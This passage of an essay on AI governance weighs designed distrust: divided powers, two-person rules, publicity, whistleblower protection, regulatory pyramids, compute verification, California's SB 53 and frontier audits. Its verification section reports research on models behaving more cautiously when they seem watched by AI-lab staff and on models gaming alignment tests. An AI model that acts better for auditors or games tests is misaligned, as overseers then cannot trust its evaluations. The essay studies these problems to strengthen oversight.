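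*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other obstacles besides distrust of the companies: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump, who might have blocked a binding law even if everyone had trusted Amodei. Nobody can say how much of the delay distrust caused, but C for the critics' refusal is probably smaller than it would be if distrust had caused all of it.

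How much the whole delay matters depends mostly on whether Amodei's forecast is right. His period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027, so if he is right, a few lost months could be most of the time available. In November 2026 he was still presenting what he called an early outline of possible legislation. It covered risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Congress would need to pass a law and an agency would need to hire people who could enforce it, which would be hard to do by March.

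Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In terms of the calculation, he thinks r is close to zero. If it is, he is right that the public loses little by waiting. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how dangerous the next year will be, and neither can settle that by questioning the other's motives.

Waiting has also had at least one benefit. If Congress had trusted Anthropic enough to enact its draft as written in September, the country might now have a law that overrode stronger state rules and could be difficult to repeal. Critics found these faults within days of the leak. But finding them required only the wariness that Ullmann-Margalit describes, and legislators could have examined the bill just as closely while working to pass a better one. Karpf's distrust supports that work, because he wants the state to impose rules that the companies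 can't revise. People who distrust the companies but also oppose such rules must rely on Sacks's market pressure and lawsuits, or on the companies' good faith, which they doubt.

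## Institutions designed on distrust, and what they cost

Rules that AI companies can't revise still need people to apply them, and those people may be careless, ambitious or corrupt. Designed distrust means building an institution to work acceptably even if they are. Most of the safeguards it uses are much older than AI, and each guards against a different failure. But decent people may behave worse when an institution treats them as knaves, a drawback that Hume's maxim about knaves leaves out.

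### Divided powers

Dividing power makes it harder for one person or faction to take over a whole institution. *A republican dispersion of powers* (Pettit, 2020) describes three ways to do it. A constitution can separate powers, as when courts apply laws that a parliament makes. It can make people share a power, as Rome did with its two consuls. Or it can outsource a power to a body such as an electoral commission, whose judgement the government can't easily resist.

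A company that held a dangerous AI system could bar the team that built a model from deciding whether it was safe, require both the chief executive and a safety committee to approve the model's release, and have an outside body set the level of danger at which work had to stop.

Dividing power too much can paralyse an institution. Pettit compares lawmaking to publishing, where an author writes and editors can reject or revise. In Australia the governing party writes nearly all the laws, while courts, statutory authorities, the press and protesters act as editors. In the United States any member of Congress can try to act as author or editor, so laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal. Pettit prefers the Australian arrangement. For an AI steward, that arrangement would mean a single management that can propose actions and several independent bodies that can refuse them.

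Even that would be too slow in an emergency. If thieves are copying a model, nobody should need three signatures to disconnect the computers. A sensible design would require several people to agree before the steward does something dangerous with the system, but let any one of them shut it down.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule protects against a single corrupt or unstable insider. American missile crews need two officers to launch, so one deranged officer can't start a war. But the president alone can order a launch, and the two officers then carry out one person's decision. An AI company could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, any suspension of monitoring and any change to what a model is trained to do. If the chief executive could waive the rule, it would still protect the public from lower-ranking employees, but not from the chief executive.

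In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) points out that a second person guards better against bad motives than against bad judgement. Citing the political theorist Jon Elster, he says that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their views.

Requiring two reviewers to approve each request can change which mistakes they make without reducing the total. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer judges 80% of requests correctly, independently of the other, and half of all requests are improper. One reviewer alone would approve 20% of the improper requests and refuse 20% of the proper ones. If both have to approve, they let through only 4% of the improper requests but refuse 36% of the proper ones, so they still get 20% of all requests wrong. The rule is still worth having if a stolen model is much worse than a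 delayed experiment.

Extra people can also weaken security. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that adding guards may make a nuclear site less secure, because each new guard is another possible thief and each may take less care when others are there. Similarly, two engineers who approve each other's requests all day could easily stop reading them.

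### Publicity

Officials who share power can still collude, especially in private. Jeremy Bentham's remedy was publicity. In his "Essay on Political Tactics", written around 1791, he considered the objection that publishing a parliament's proceedings is a system of distrust. He agreed that it was, but argued that "every good political institution is founded upon this base", since the people we should most distrust are those with great authority and great temptations to abuse it.

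Bentham also expected publicity to give people confidence in their rulers. Jonathan Bruno's reading of Bentham in "Vigilance and Confidence" (2017) centres on this double purpose. On this reading, public vigilance and confidence support each other, because people who can see what a parliament does have grounds to trust it when it behaves well. They lack those grounds when it meets in secret, even if its members are honest.

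Bentham thought publishing the proceedings would be useful even if most people didn't read them or couldn't judge them. He divided the public into people who take no interest in politics, people who borrow their opinions from others, and a small number who judge for themselves. Those who judge for themselves will form opinions with or without the facts, so he thought they had better have them, and the people who borrow opinions would then have better ones to borrow. O'Neill similarly thinks most people need a usable summary from someone who can assess the evidence, but she worries much more than Bentham did about what people will write when they know that everyone can read it.

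He allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish the guilty too severely. The first exception would let an AI steward withhold its test questions and security details. But after each decision, the steward could still publish who approved a release, who objected and why, with a short delay if security required it.

### Protected whistleblowing

Publicity fails if the people who decide what to publish are the ones with something to hide. Their subordinates often know what is being hidden, but can lose their jobs for revealing it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. This gave people who might have warned the public a large financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report.

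Protecting workers who report means that their employer can't punish them and that someone outside the company has to listen. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A steward's staff also need a confidential route to officials who are allowed to see the details, so that an employee who knows a model could help make a weapon doesn't have to choose between staying silent and going to the press.

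Workers may be especially good at monitoring safety when they share the danger. In *Balancing Punishment and Persuasion*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite credits miners' unions and workers' own inspections of tunnels with helping to cut deaths in coal mines more than a hundredfold during the 20th century. Machinery and the law also changed a great deal over that time, so the unions and inspections don't account for the whole reduction. AI engineers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but unlike miners, many of them own shares that gain value from a quick release.

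### Removal and sanctions

Exposure achieves little if the people exposed can carry on as before. Removing them from office prevents this, and fixed terms do so without anyone having to prove misconduct. Laux suggests rotating the outside assessors of AI systems so that they don't depend on repeat business from one client. He admits that new assessors will know less, because the work takes time to learn.

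Removing an AI steward is also difficult because a company that loses its licence still has the model's weights on its computers and staff who know how to run it. When regulators close a failing bank, they have someone ready to take over the accounts. Regulators of an AI steward would likewise need a named custodian with the skill to secure the system on the day the steward is removed.

A regulator whose only sanction is removal will hardly ever use it, because it is so drastic. Braithwaite's answer, in his chapter "Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust" (1998), is a regulatory pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence only if the company keeps failing. A company that reported a break-in 29 days late might get a visit and a deadline for fixing its procedures, and might face prosecution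 after a third late report.

According to The Regulatory Review's interview, how often a regulator prosecutes is apparently a weak predictor of whether companies comply. But prosecutions can help a great deal by making companies take the talks lower down the pyramid seriously. Braithwaite and his colleagues later added a second pyramid, based on support instead of punishment, in which leading firms raise their own standards and then help the laggards improve.

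The enforcement pyramid depends on the regulator having time to escalate. Starting with persuasion is a good policy for late paperwork, but not when the first offence might be the release of a model that helps someone make a pathogen. For a few acts like that, the regulator would have to start near the top.

### Can built-in distrust produce trust?

Braithwaite thinks that institutions should contain a great deal of distrust so that people can trust each other in everyday life. An inspector can treat a manager as honest when she knows that the law will deal with him if he is not. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997), argues more broadly that democracy produces a culture of trust because it builds distrust into its institutions. Elections, divided powers and courts are designed on the assumption that rulers may misbehave. Laux quotes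 him as saying that they provide "backup or insurance" for people who are willing to risk trusting.

The insurance argument explains why someone would take a risk, but insurance isn't obviously trust. If I lend money to a stranger only because a court will get it back for me, I am relying on the court. Sztompka would have to reply that people who begin with small, insured risks learn who is trustworthy and then go further. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a collection from the research programme Hardin helped lead, describes this process in its introduction, where neutral and reliable state institutions let people start dealing with each other at low risk and insure them if their trust fails.

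Sztompka adds a second condition, that democracies should use their built-in distrust sparingly. If courts convicted ministers every week, citizens would conclude, probably correctly, that ministers were corrupt. But rare use can mean either that there is little wrongdoing or that the checks don't work. The same ambiguity arises when testers have never called a model unsafe. Outsiders can find out whether an AI company's review board would ever block a release only if somebody occasionally tests the board, for example by submitting a release that it ought to refuse.

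The evidence also counts against a simple version of Sztompka's claim. *worrying about trust* discusses a 2005 collection, edited by Mattei Dogan, that examined levels of distrust in 30 European democracies and supported the view in its title that politicians had lost credit. Distrust was particularly acute in post-communist countries, which had only recently acquired free elections and independent courts. Sztompka could reply that trust needs time, or that he meant a general culture of trust and not confidence in politicians. Either reply is fair, but each makes his claim harder to test.

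*Whom Can We Trust?* supports scepticism towards government because it keeps officials responsive, but only where citizens can see enough to be "constructively vigilant". It warns that widespread and deep distrust can damage institutions and people's willingness to cooperate. A steward that built in all the safeguards but let nobody see them working would therefore get little of the benefit of scepticism.

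### Laux's principles and the EU AI Act

Laux applies Sztompka's idea to the people meant to oversee AI systems. They fail in two main ways. Some lack competence and defer to the machine when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. Others have bad incentives, such as boredom, too little time or a wish to please whoever pays them. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six that should guard against these failures.

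He wrote while the European Union's AI Act was still a set of competing drafts. Compared with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, his six principles come out as follows:

| Principle | What Laux proposes | What the adopted Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that human overseers can do the job | A duty to appoint competent, trained overseers, but none to test how well they perform |
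| Periodical mandates | Some rotation of outside assessors | Certificates that expire after four or five years, but no duty to change assessor |
| Collective decisions | More than one decision-maker | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
| Limited competence of institutions | Several skilled supervisors that can check each other | Supervision shared between national authorities and the European Commission, with a panel of independent scientists |
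| Justiciability and accountability | Ways for affected people to complain, appeal and perhaps sue | A right to complain to an authority and, for some decisions, to an explanation |
| Transparency | Publication of how oversight works and how well | A public database of many high-risk systems, but no duty to publish overseers' results |

The two-person check is the EU AI Act's clearest example of designed distrust, but its exceptions weaken it considerably. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it considers the check disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match can do a person the most harm.

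Laux had hoped for progress on liability too, but the Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. That November, it also proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The delay would be up to 16 months for uses such as biometric identification.

For a steward of dangerous AI, the Act's scope matters more than these details. Most of the table concerns AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring or policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test them, secure them and report serious incidents, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could hold a very dangerous system that the Act doesn't cover. The developers' duties also apply mainly to models that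 companies put on the European market. A company that kept its most powerful model for its own use might not have these duties, even though many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents happened before the public had access to the models.

Laux expects all his principles, where they apply, to help against bad incentives. He is much less sure that they improve competence. Rotation may reduce it, and group decisions improve it only under the right voting rules. Designed distrust was invented to restrain ambitious rulers, and it does less to help a well-meaning company whose tests don't measure what the company thinks they measure.

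In an earlier article, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2023), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also criticise the EU for treating "trustworthy" as if it meant "acceptably risky". They doubt that the Act can engineer citizens' trust, and warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

### When cheap checking keeps developers honest

Each of these devices costs something to run. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how the cost of checking affects repeated interactions between users and developers of AI. Developers choose between safe AI, which costs them extra, and unsafe AI, which exposes them to a penalty. Users choose how readily to adopt the AI and how often to pay for a check on the developer. Trust in this model means only that users check less often.

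Users have five strategies. They can always adopt and never check, never adopt, or check every round and stop using the AI once it proves unsafe. The other two are variations on constant checking. In one, users switch to occasional checks after several safe rounds, and in the other, they give up on a developer after several unsafe rounds and then check again only occasionally. Over time, players copy whoever is earning more.

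In many of the simulations, a developer gains 4 whenever a user adopts its product, safety costs 0.5, the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1, and each relationship lasts ten rounds. A developer's average earnings per round are then:

| Type of user | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts, never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Checks and leaves if the AI is unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Never adopts | −0.5 | 0 |

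When users never check, a developer does better by being safe only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, and here it is much smaller. But an unsafe developer is paid only once by a user who checks and then loses that customer, so being safe is easily the better choice with such users. If everyone adopts at first, these figures imply that a developer does better by being safe once about 11% of users check.

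Checking stops being worthwhile for users once it has made all developers safe. Users who never check then get the same product without the burden of checking, so others copy them. Eventually too few people check, and unsafe developers return.

Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can last. In the first, AI is unsafe and nobody uses it. In the second, it is unsafe but useful enough that everyone uses it. In the third, it is safe and everyone uses it, which can last only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. A large penalty doesn't rule out the first outcome, because a developer without customers pays no penalty and would only lose money by making its product safe.

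They conclude that good outcomes need both cheap checking and real penalties, but their simulations are a little more encouraging. Even when the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety, developers quickly became safe if checking was cheap, because vigilant users stayed common. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it cost 1, a quarter of what a user gains from safe AI, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and eventually nobody adopted AI. In a separate version where players learned by trial and error, safe development survived higher checking costs, mainly because some users kept experimenting with vigilance.

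The model has a fixed penalty instead of a regulator that could be lazy or corrupt, and it assumes that all users are equally able to check. For dangerous AI, its most important gap is that it assumes the people at risk are also the customers. Users in the model protect themselves mainly by leaving. The farmer on another continent can't leave, so for her the company always faces the first row of the table. Only the penalty protects her, and it must exceed the cost of safety even after allowing for the chance that nobody notices the offence. If regulators catch one offence in four, the penalty must be more than four times what safety costs.

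By that standard the EU's fines look small. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. If delaying a model for safety would cost the company more than that, paying the fine is cheaper, even if the company is certain to be caught. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is a more serious threat.

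### Frey's objection

The model assumes that developers care only about what they earn. In "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues" (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that institutions built on this assumption can make it come true. Many people, he says, obey the law and pay their taxes partly because they think they should. When laws treat them as cheats, they conclude that nobody recognises or expects their honesty. Some then stop complying voluntarily, and the state needs more inspectors to make up for it.

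Part of Frey's evidence comes from Switzerland, where tax evasion was lower in cantons that gave citizens more direct say over policy. He takes this as a sign that people behave better when the state shows that it trusts them. The comparison can't show that trust caused the difference, because cantons with public-spirited citizens may also be more likely to give them more say.

Distrusting citizens is also different from distrusting their rulers. Hume and Madison were mainly worried about rulers. Frey wants citizens to have extensive rights to take part in decisions, such as through referendums, which let them overrule politicians. His remedy for distrust of the public therefore relies partly on distrust of the government. A law that let the public's representatives inspect an AI company would be compatible with his argument, although he would want to know how the inspections affected the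 people who worked there.

### The experiment on hidden costs

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how people respond to being controlled. They paired students anonymously. One student, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to the other, the principal, who had none. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent transferred. Before the transfer, the principal chose either to leave the agent free or to impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the treatment. Agents said what they would transfer in each case before they learned the principal's choice.

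A purely selfish agent would transfer nothing if free and exactly the minimum if not, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose it. The mean transfers were quite different:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Mean transfer when left free | Mean transfer under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

With the lowest minimum, principals who imposed it got less than half as much as those who didn't. With the highest, the gain from forcing selfish agents to pay roughly offset the loss of goodwill. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. In another treatment, the experimenters set the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen to impose it. Agents seem to have resented the principal's decision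 more than the minimum itself.

Later results are weaker. "Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension" (Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, 2012) repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in all. Some agents did hold back under control, but usually not enough to make control significantly less effective. The hidden costs probably exist, but they are unlikely to halve what people contribute.

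Some kinds of control also seem to provoke less resentment than others. In "Legitimacy of Control" (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic predicted that people would accept control more readily if it wasn't aimed only at them, or if it protected something that already belonged to the principal. Their experiments confirmed both predictions.

Evidence from real regulation is thinner. *Whom Can We Trust?* reports James Walker and Elinor Ostrom's view that government or market incentives for managing shared resources sometimes hinder trust and cooperation. *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance* discusses how regulation may crowd out people's own motivation, but says the causal relationship between trust and regulation remains poorly understood.

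### Being trusted as a motive

In "The Cunning of Trust" (1995), Pettit argues that trust can partly substitute for control. He assumes that people want others to think well of them. Someone who visibly relies on another person shows that she thinks he is reliable. If he lets her down, he loses her good opinion and that of anyone watching, so he has a reason to do what she relies on him to do even if he is neither kind nor loyal. Pettit calls trust "cunning" because it works through vanity, which is much more common than virtue.

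Close supervision can remove this motive. If inspectors watch everything a company does, observers will credit them for its good behavior, and nobody at the company will earn esteem by being careful. A regulator who publicly leaves some things to the company's discretion gives its managers a reason to show that they deserve the trust.

Pettit's mechanism works only if people choose to trust. Relying on a company is no compliment to it when there is no alternative, and most of the people whom dangerous AI could harm have none. Betrayals must also be visible, since nobody loses esteem for an undiscovered failure. And the company's leaders must care what the people who trust them think, but in practice they may care mostly about the opinions of investors and rival engineers. The mechanism is therefore some help to a regulator who meets the company's managers every month, but it gives the wider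 public very little protection.

### From students to companies

Like the trust game, these experiments involved too little money to be a good guide to how a board of directors would behave. But crowding out may persist when the stakes are higher. In 1993 Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included an offer of compensation. This evidence comes from a survey and concerns payment rather than control, but the residents were considering a serious and lasting risk.

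Inspectors deal with a company's managers, who can feel hurt when they are distrusted. "Trust and Compliance" (1994), a study of Australian nursing homes by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, found that homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspecting a nursing home is closer to inspecting an AI company than any laboratory game is, but the inspectors may have been friendlier to managers who already meant to improve.

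The experiment is also a poor guide to dangerous AI because Falk and Kosfeld's principals wanted a high average transfer, while people at risk from a dangerous system care much more about the worst case. In the treatment with a minimum of 10, control lowered the mean transfer from 23.0 to 17.5, but it also ruled out transfers below 10. If any transfer below 10 meant a catastrophe, the principal should have imposed the minimum and put up with the resentment. Similarly, a rule requiring at least two people to copy a model's weights is worth having if it stops one thief, even if it irritates a hundred honest engineers.

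Crowding out is a bigger worry for work that no rule can specify. For example, no minimum requirement covers whether an engineer who notices something odd in a test result looks into it or goes home. If her company has taught her to do exactly what the checklist says, she may not look into it. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, sides with the tradition that regards civic virtue as at least as important to democracy as constitutional checks. An AI company needs some equivalent too, because the people who wrote its rules hadn't seen the next model.

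The research gives some guidance on which devices such an engineer would mind least. She is less likely to take offence at a rule that an outside body imposes on everyone, including the chief executive, than at one her manager introduces for her team after a disagreement. A two-person rule can be a relief, because it protects an honest employee from suspicion when something goes missing. Publishing who approved a decision credits careful people as well as exposing careless ones, so it works with the motive Pettit describes. Divided powers and fixed terms apply to an office whoever holds it, so they don't reflect on the current holder.

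Detailed targets and constant surveillance of individual staff are more likely to do harm. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit recommends that institutions first choose suitable people, then use rewards and penalties that support the motives those people already have, and reserve heavy sanctions for the knaves who get through. This fits Braithwaite's pyramid, and it would suit most of what an AI company does. The exceptions are the few acts that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone does them, for which heavy precautions have to apply to everyone from the start.

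Crowding out could do the most damage to whistleblowing, because it is the only device here that depends on conscience. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, but an employee still has to decide that the danger is her concern. A company that reads its engineers' messages to catch leaks may prevent the theft of a model, but it may also teach the people most likely to report a hidden failure to stay quiet.

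## What verification can replace, and who checks the checkers

When employees stay quiet, outsiders have only the company's word for what happens inside it, unless they can check for themselves. Verification means checking a party's claims or conduct without relying on its word. O'Neill argues in her Reith Lectures that people who have guarantees or proofs don't need trust, but that every guarantee is incomplete, so any system for preventing betrayal rests on trust in the end. For example, when auditors check a company's accounts, somebody still has to ask whether the auditors are honest.

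### Who guards the guardians?

In 2002, the year of O'Neill's lectures, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving misleading accounts from the energy company Enron. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and Congress oversees the commission. Voters are supposed to oversee Congress, but few of them have heard of the board. Each layer makes fraud harder to get away with, but there is always a last layer that nobody checks.

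The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a technical version of this regress in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984). Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for a machine. Thompson showed that a compiler could add a secret entrance to the programs it produced and pass the same trick on to every new version of itself. Someone who read every line of the source code would find nothing wrong, so she would also have to check her compiler, the compiler that produced it, and so on.

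In 2005 David Wheeler published a way to avoid most of this problem. He rebuilt the suspect compiler from its source code, starting from a different compiler written by other people, and compared the two results bit by bit. If they match, either the compiler is clean or both starting compilers contain the same hidden trick. The person checking no longer has to believe that either group of programmers is honest, only that they didn't plant the same trick, which is much easier to believe.

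People can check each other in a similar way. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes farmers who take turns drawing water from a canal. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over, and the next one would like to start early. Each watches the other, so the village needs few guards. This works because the two farmers want opposite things. If they agreed to take extra water and share it, their watching would no longer protect the farmers further down the canal. An AI company and its auditor could make a similar agreement that harms the public.

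O'Neill is right that verification can't eliminate the need for trust, but it can greatly reduce it. Suppose each checker misses a false claim 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two checkers both miss it 1% of the time, and three all miss it 0.1%. But if half of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a falsified log that the company gives to all of them, two both miss it about 5.3% of the time and three about 5.0%. The third checker then adds almost nothing, and everyone has to trust whoever keeps the log.

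### Computing power

How much trust remains depends a great deal on what the company is claiming. A claim about the computing power it used is among the easiest to check. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 chips in a data centre, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the chips can't have performed more than

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

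Nobody could have trained a model there in those 90 days using 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. Once the inspectors know the chips' top speed, they can confirm this without relying on anything the company tells them.

Counting chips doesn't show what the chips were doing, or whether the company has others elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways countries could check both without learning each other's secrets. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once.

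Inspectors could also ask for a record of the work the chips had done and repeat a random sample of that work on other machines. If 1% of the entries in the record were false, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

When Baker and colleagues wrote, much of the necessary technology had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Thompson's problem also applies here, since each country would worry that the other had tampered with the monitoring devices. The practical answer, which resembles Wheeler's, is to let both sides inspect the design and take apart devices they pick at random.

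### Procedures and SB 53

A company's claim that it followed its own procedures is harder to check, because the evidence consists mostly of records the company wrote. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies heavily on such claims. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

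*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Legislators risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

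An official can compare a company's test records with its framework without being able to judge how dangerous the model is. But the company wrote the framework, and if it promised only to carry out "appropriate" tests, almost any testing would keep that promise. Ziosi and her co-authors list how detailed these frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. That choice may matter more than the size of the fines, because officials can't verify compliance with a vague rule.

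The incident reports have a similar gap. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, almost twice California's limit for reporting critical incidents. That limit probably wouldn't have applied, because the law defines critical incidents mostly by death, injury or a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### Judgements of risk

No measurement or set of rules can settle whether a model is safe enough to release. At best, outsiders can have experts look closely and form their own view, then ask how closely the experts were able to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for rating this. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes independent audits.

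The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. A first-level audit is limited in time and access, and relies a good deal on what the company tells the auditors. At the fourth level, auditors check continuously, and their findings should be reliable even if the company tries to deceive them. Countries would need roughly this level of assurance before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

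A high level means that less of the auditors' conclusion rests on the company's word. Knowing this helps a reader who can't follow the conclusion itself, just as it helps to know whether a surveyor went inside the house. A high level doesn't mean that the model is safe, since a thorough audit may find that it is dangerous.

| Kind of claim | Example | Method of checking | What outsiders still have to trust |
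|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fact | A data centre performed fewer than 10²⁶ operations | Count and meter the chips, and repeat a sample of the work | That no hidden data centre exists and nobody tampered with the devices |
| Compliance with a procedure | The company ran the tests its framework requires | Compare its records with the framework | That the records are genuine and the framework requires the right tests |
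| Judgement of risk | The model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Give independent experts access to the model, records and staff | The experts' honesty and, unless they publish their evidence, their judgement |

Auditors of AI have a difficulty that auditors of accounts don't, because a model may change its behaviour depending on who seems to be using it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. So a company could be honest with its auditors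 and still show them a model that behaves better for them than for anyone else.

### Cotra on claims too vague to check

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verification is premature, because AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She works at the non-profit evaluator METR, so she is questioning how other people describe her own job.

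Part of the reason is that the science is young. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may do well because it learned in training to game such tests. Nobody can confidently say how risky the next few months will be either, because nobody knows how suddenly AI might begin to improve itself. An auditor who claimed to verify that the risk was low would mostly be giving a second opinion.

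Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence in various ways, and publish as much of it as they could. In O'Neill's terms, readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but they could check their competence by looking at the evidence and reaching their own conclusions.

She expects this to make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. It would also bring in scientists who would suffer in a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from going faster. She doesn't think complete openness is possible. METR's report on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but left out the instructions its investigators gave to AI models.

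Most people can't interpret this sort of evidence and will still need proxy evidence from someone who can. They benefit indirectly, because an evaluator who knows rivals will read the data has reason to write an honest summary. This is close to Bentham's argument for publishing parliament's proceedings even if few people read them.

A more serious problem is that publishing can hurt the company that does it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that a company that documents its systems' weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them. A competitor that publishes little avoids this. Buyers can't tell careful companies from careless ones with the same marketing, so they discount everyone's claims, and the careful company earns nothing extra for its care. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification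 as a remedy. For Cotra's purposes, requiring every frontier developer to publish the same kinds of evidence would help more.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the fullest trial of these ideas so far. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because better evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release.

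Anyone with the survey responses could have found the missing answer and seen that it was a mistake without METR's opinion on catastrophic risk. METR also updated its review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but kept the original available and recommended reading that version. This let readers find out what had been wrong with Anthropic's report even if Anthropic corrected it.

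The larger project began in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

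They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In their main published measurement, Anthropic's models had been gaining 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many tests of ability. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

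That last finding is a problem for anyone relying on chip counts, because inspectors could have verified every chip at Anthropic and still missed the acceleration.

Inside access affected the result. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that ability jumped once with no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue this. He also says METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, which is some reason to think they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

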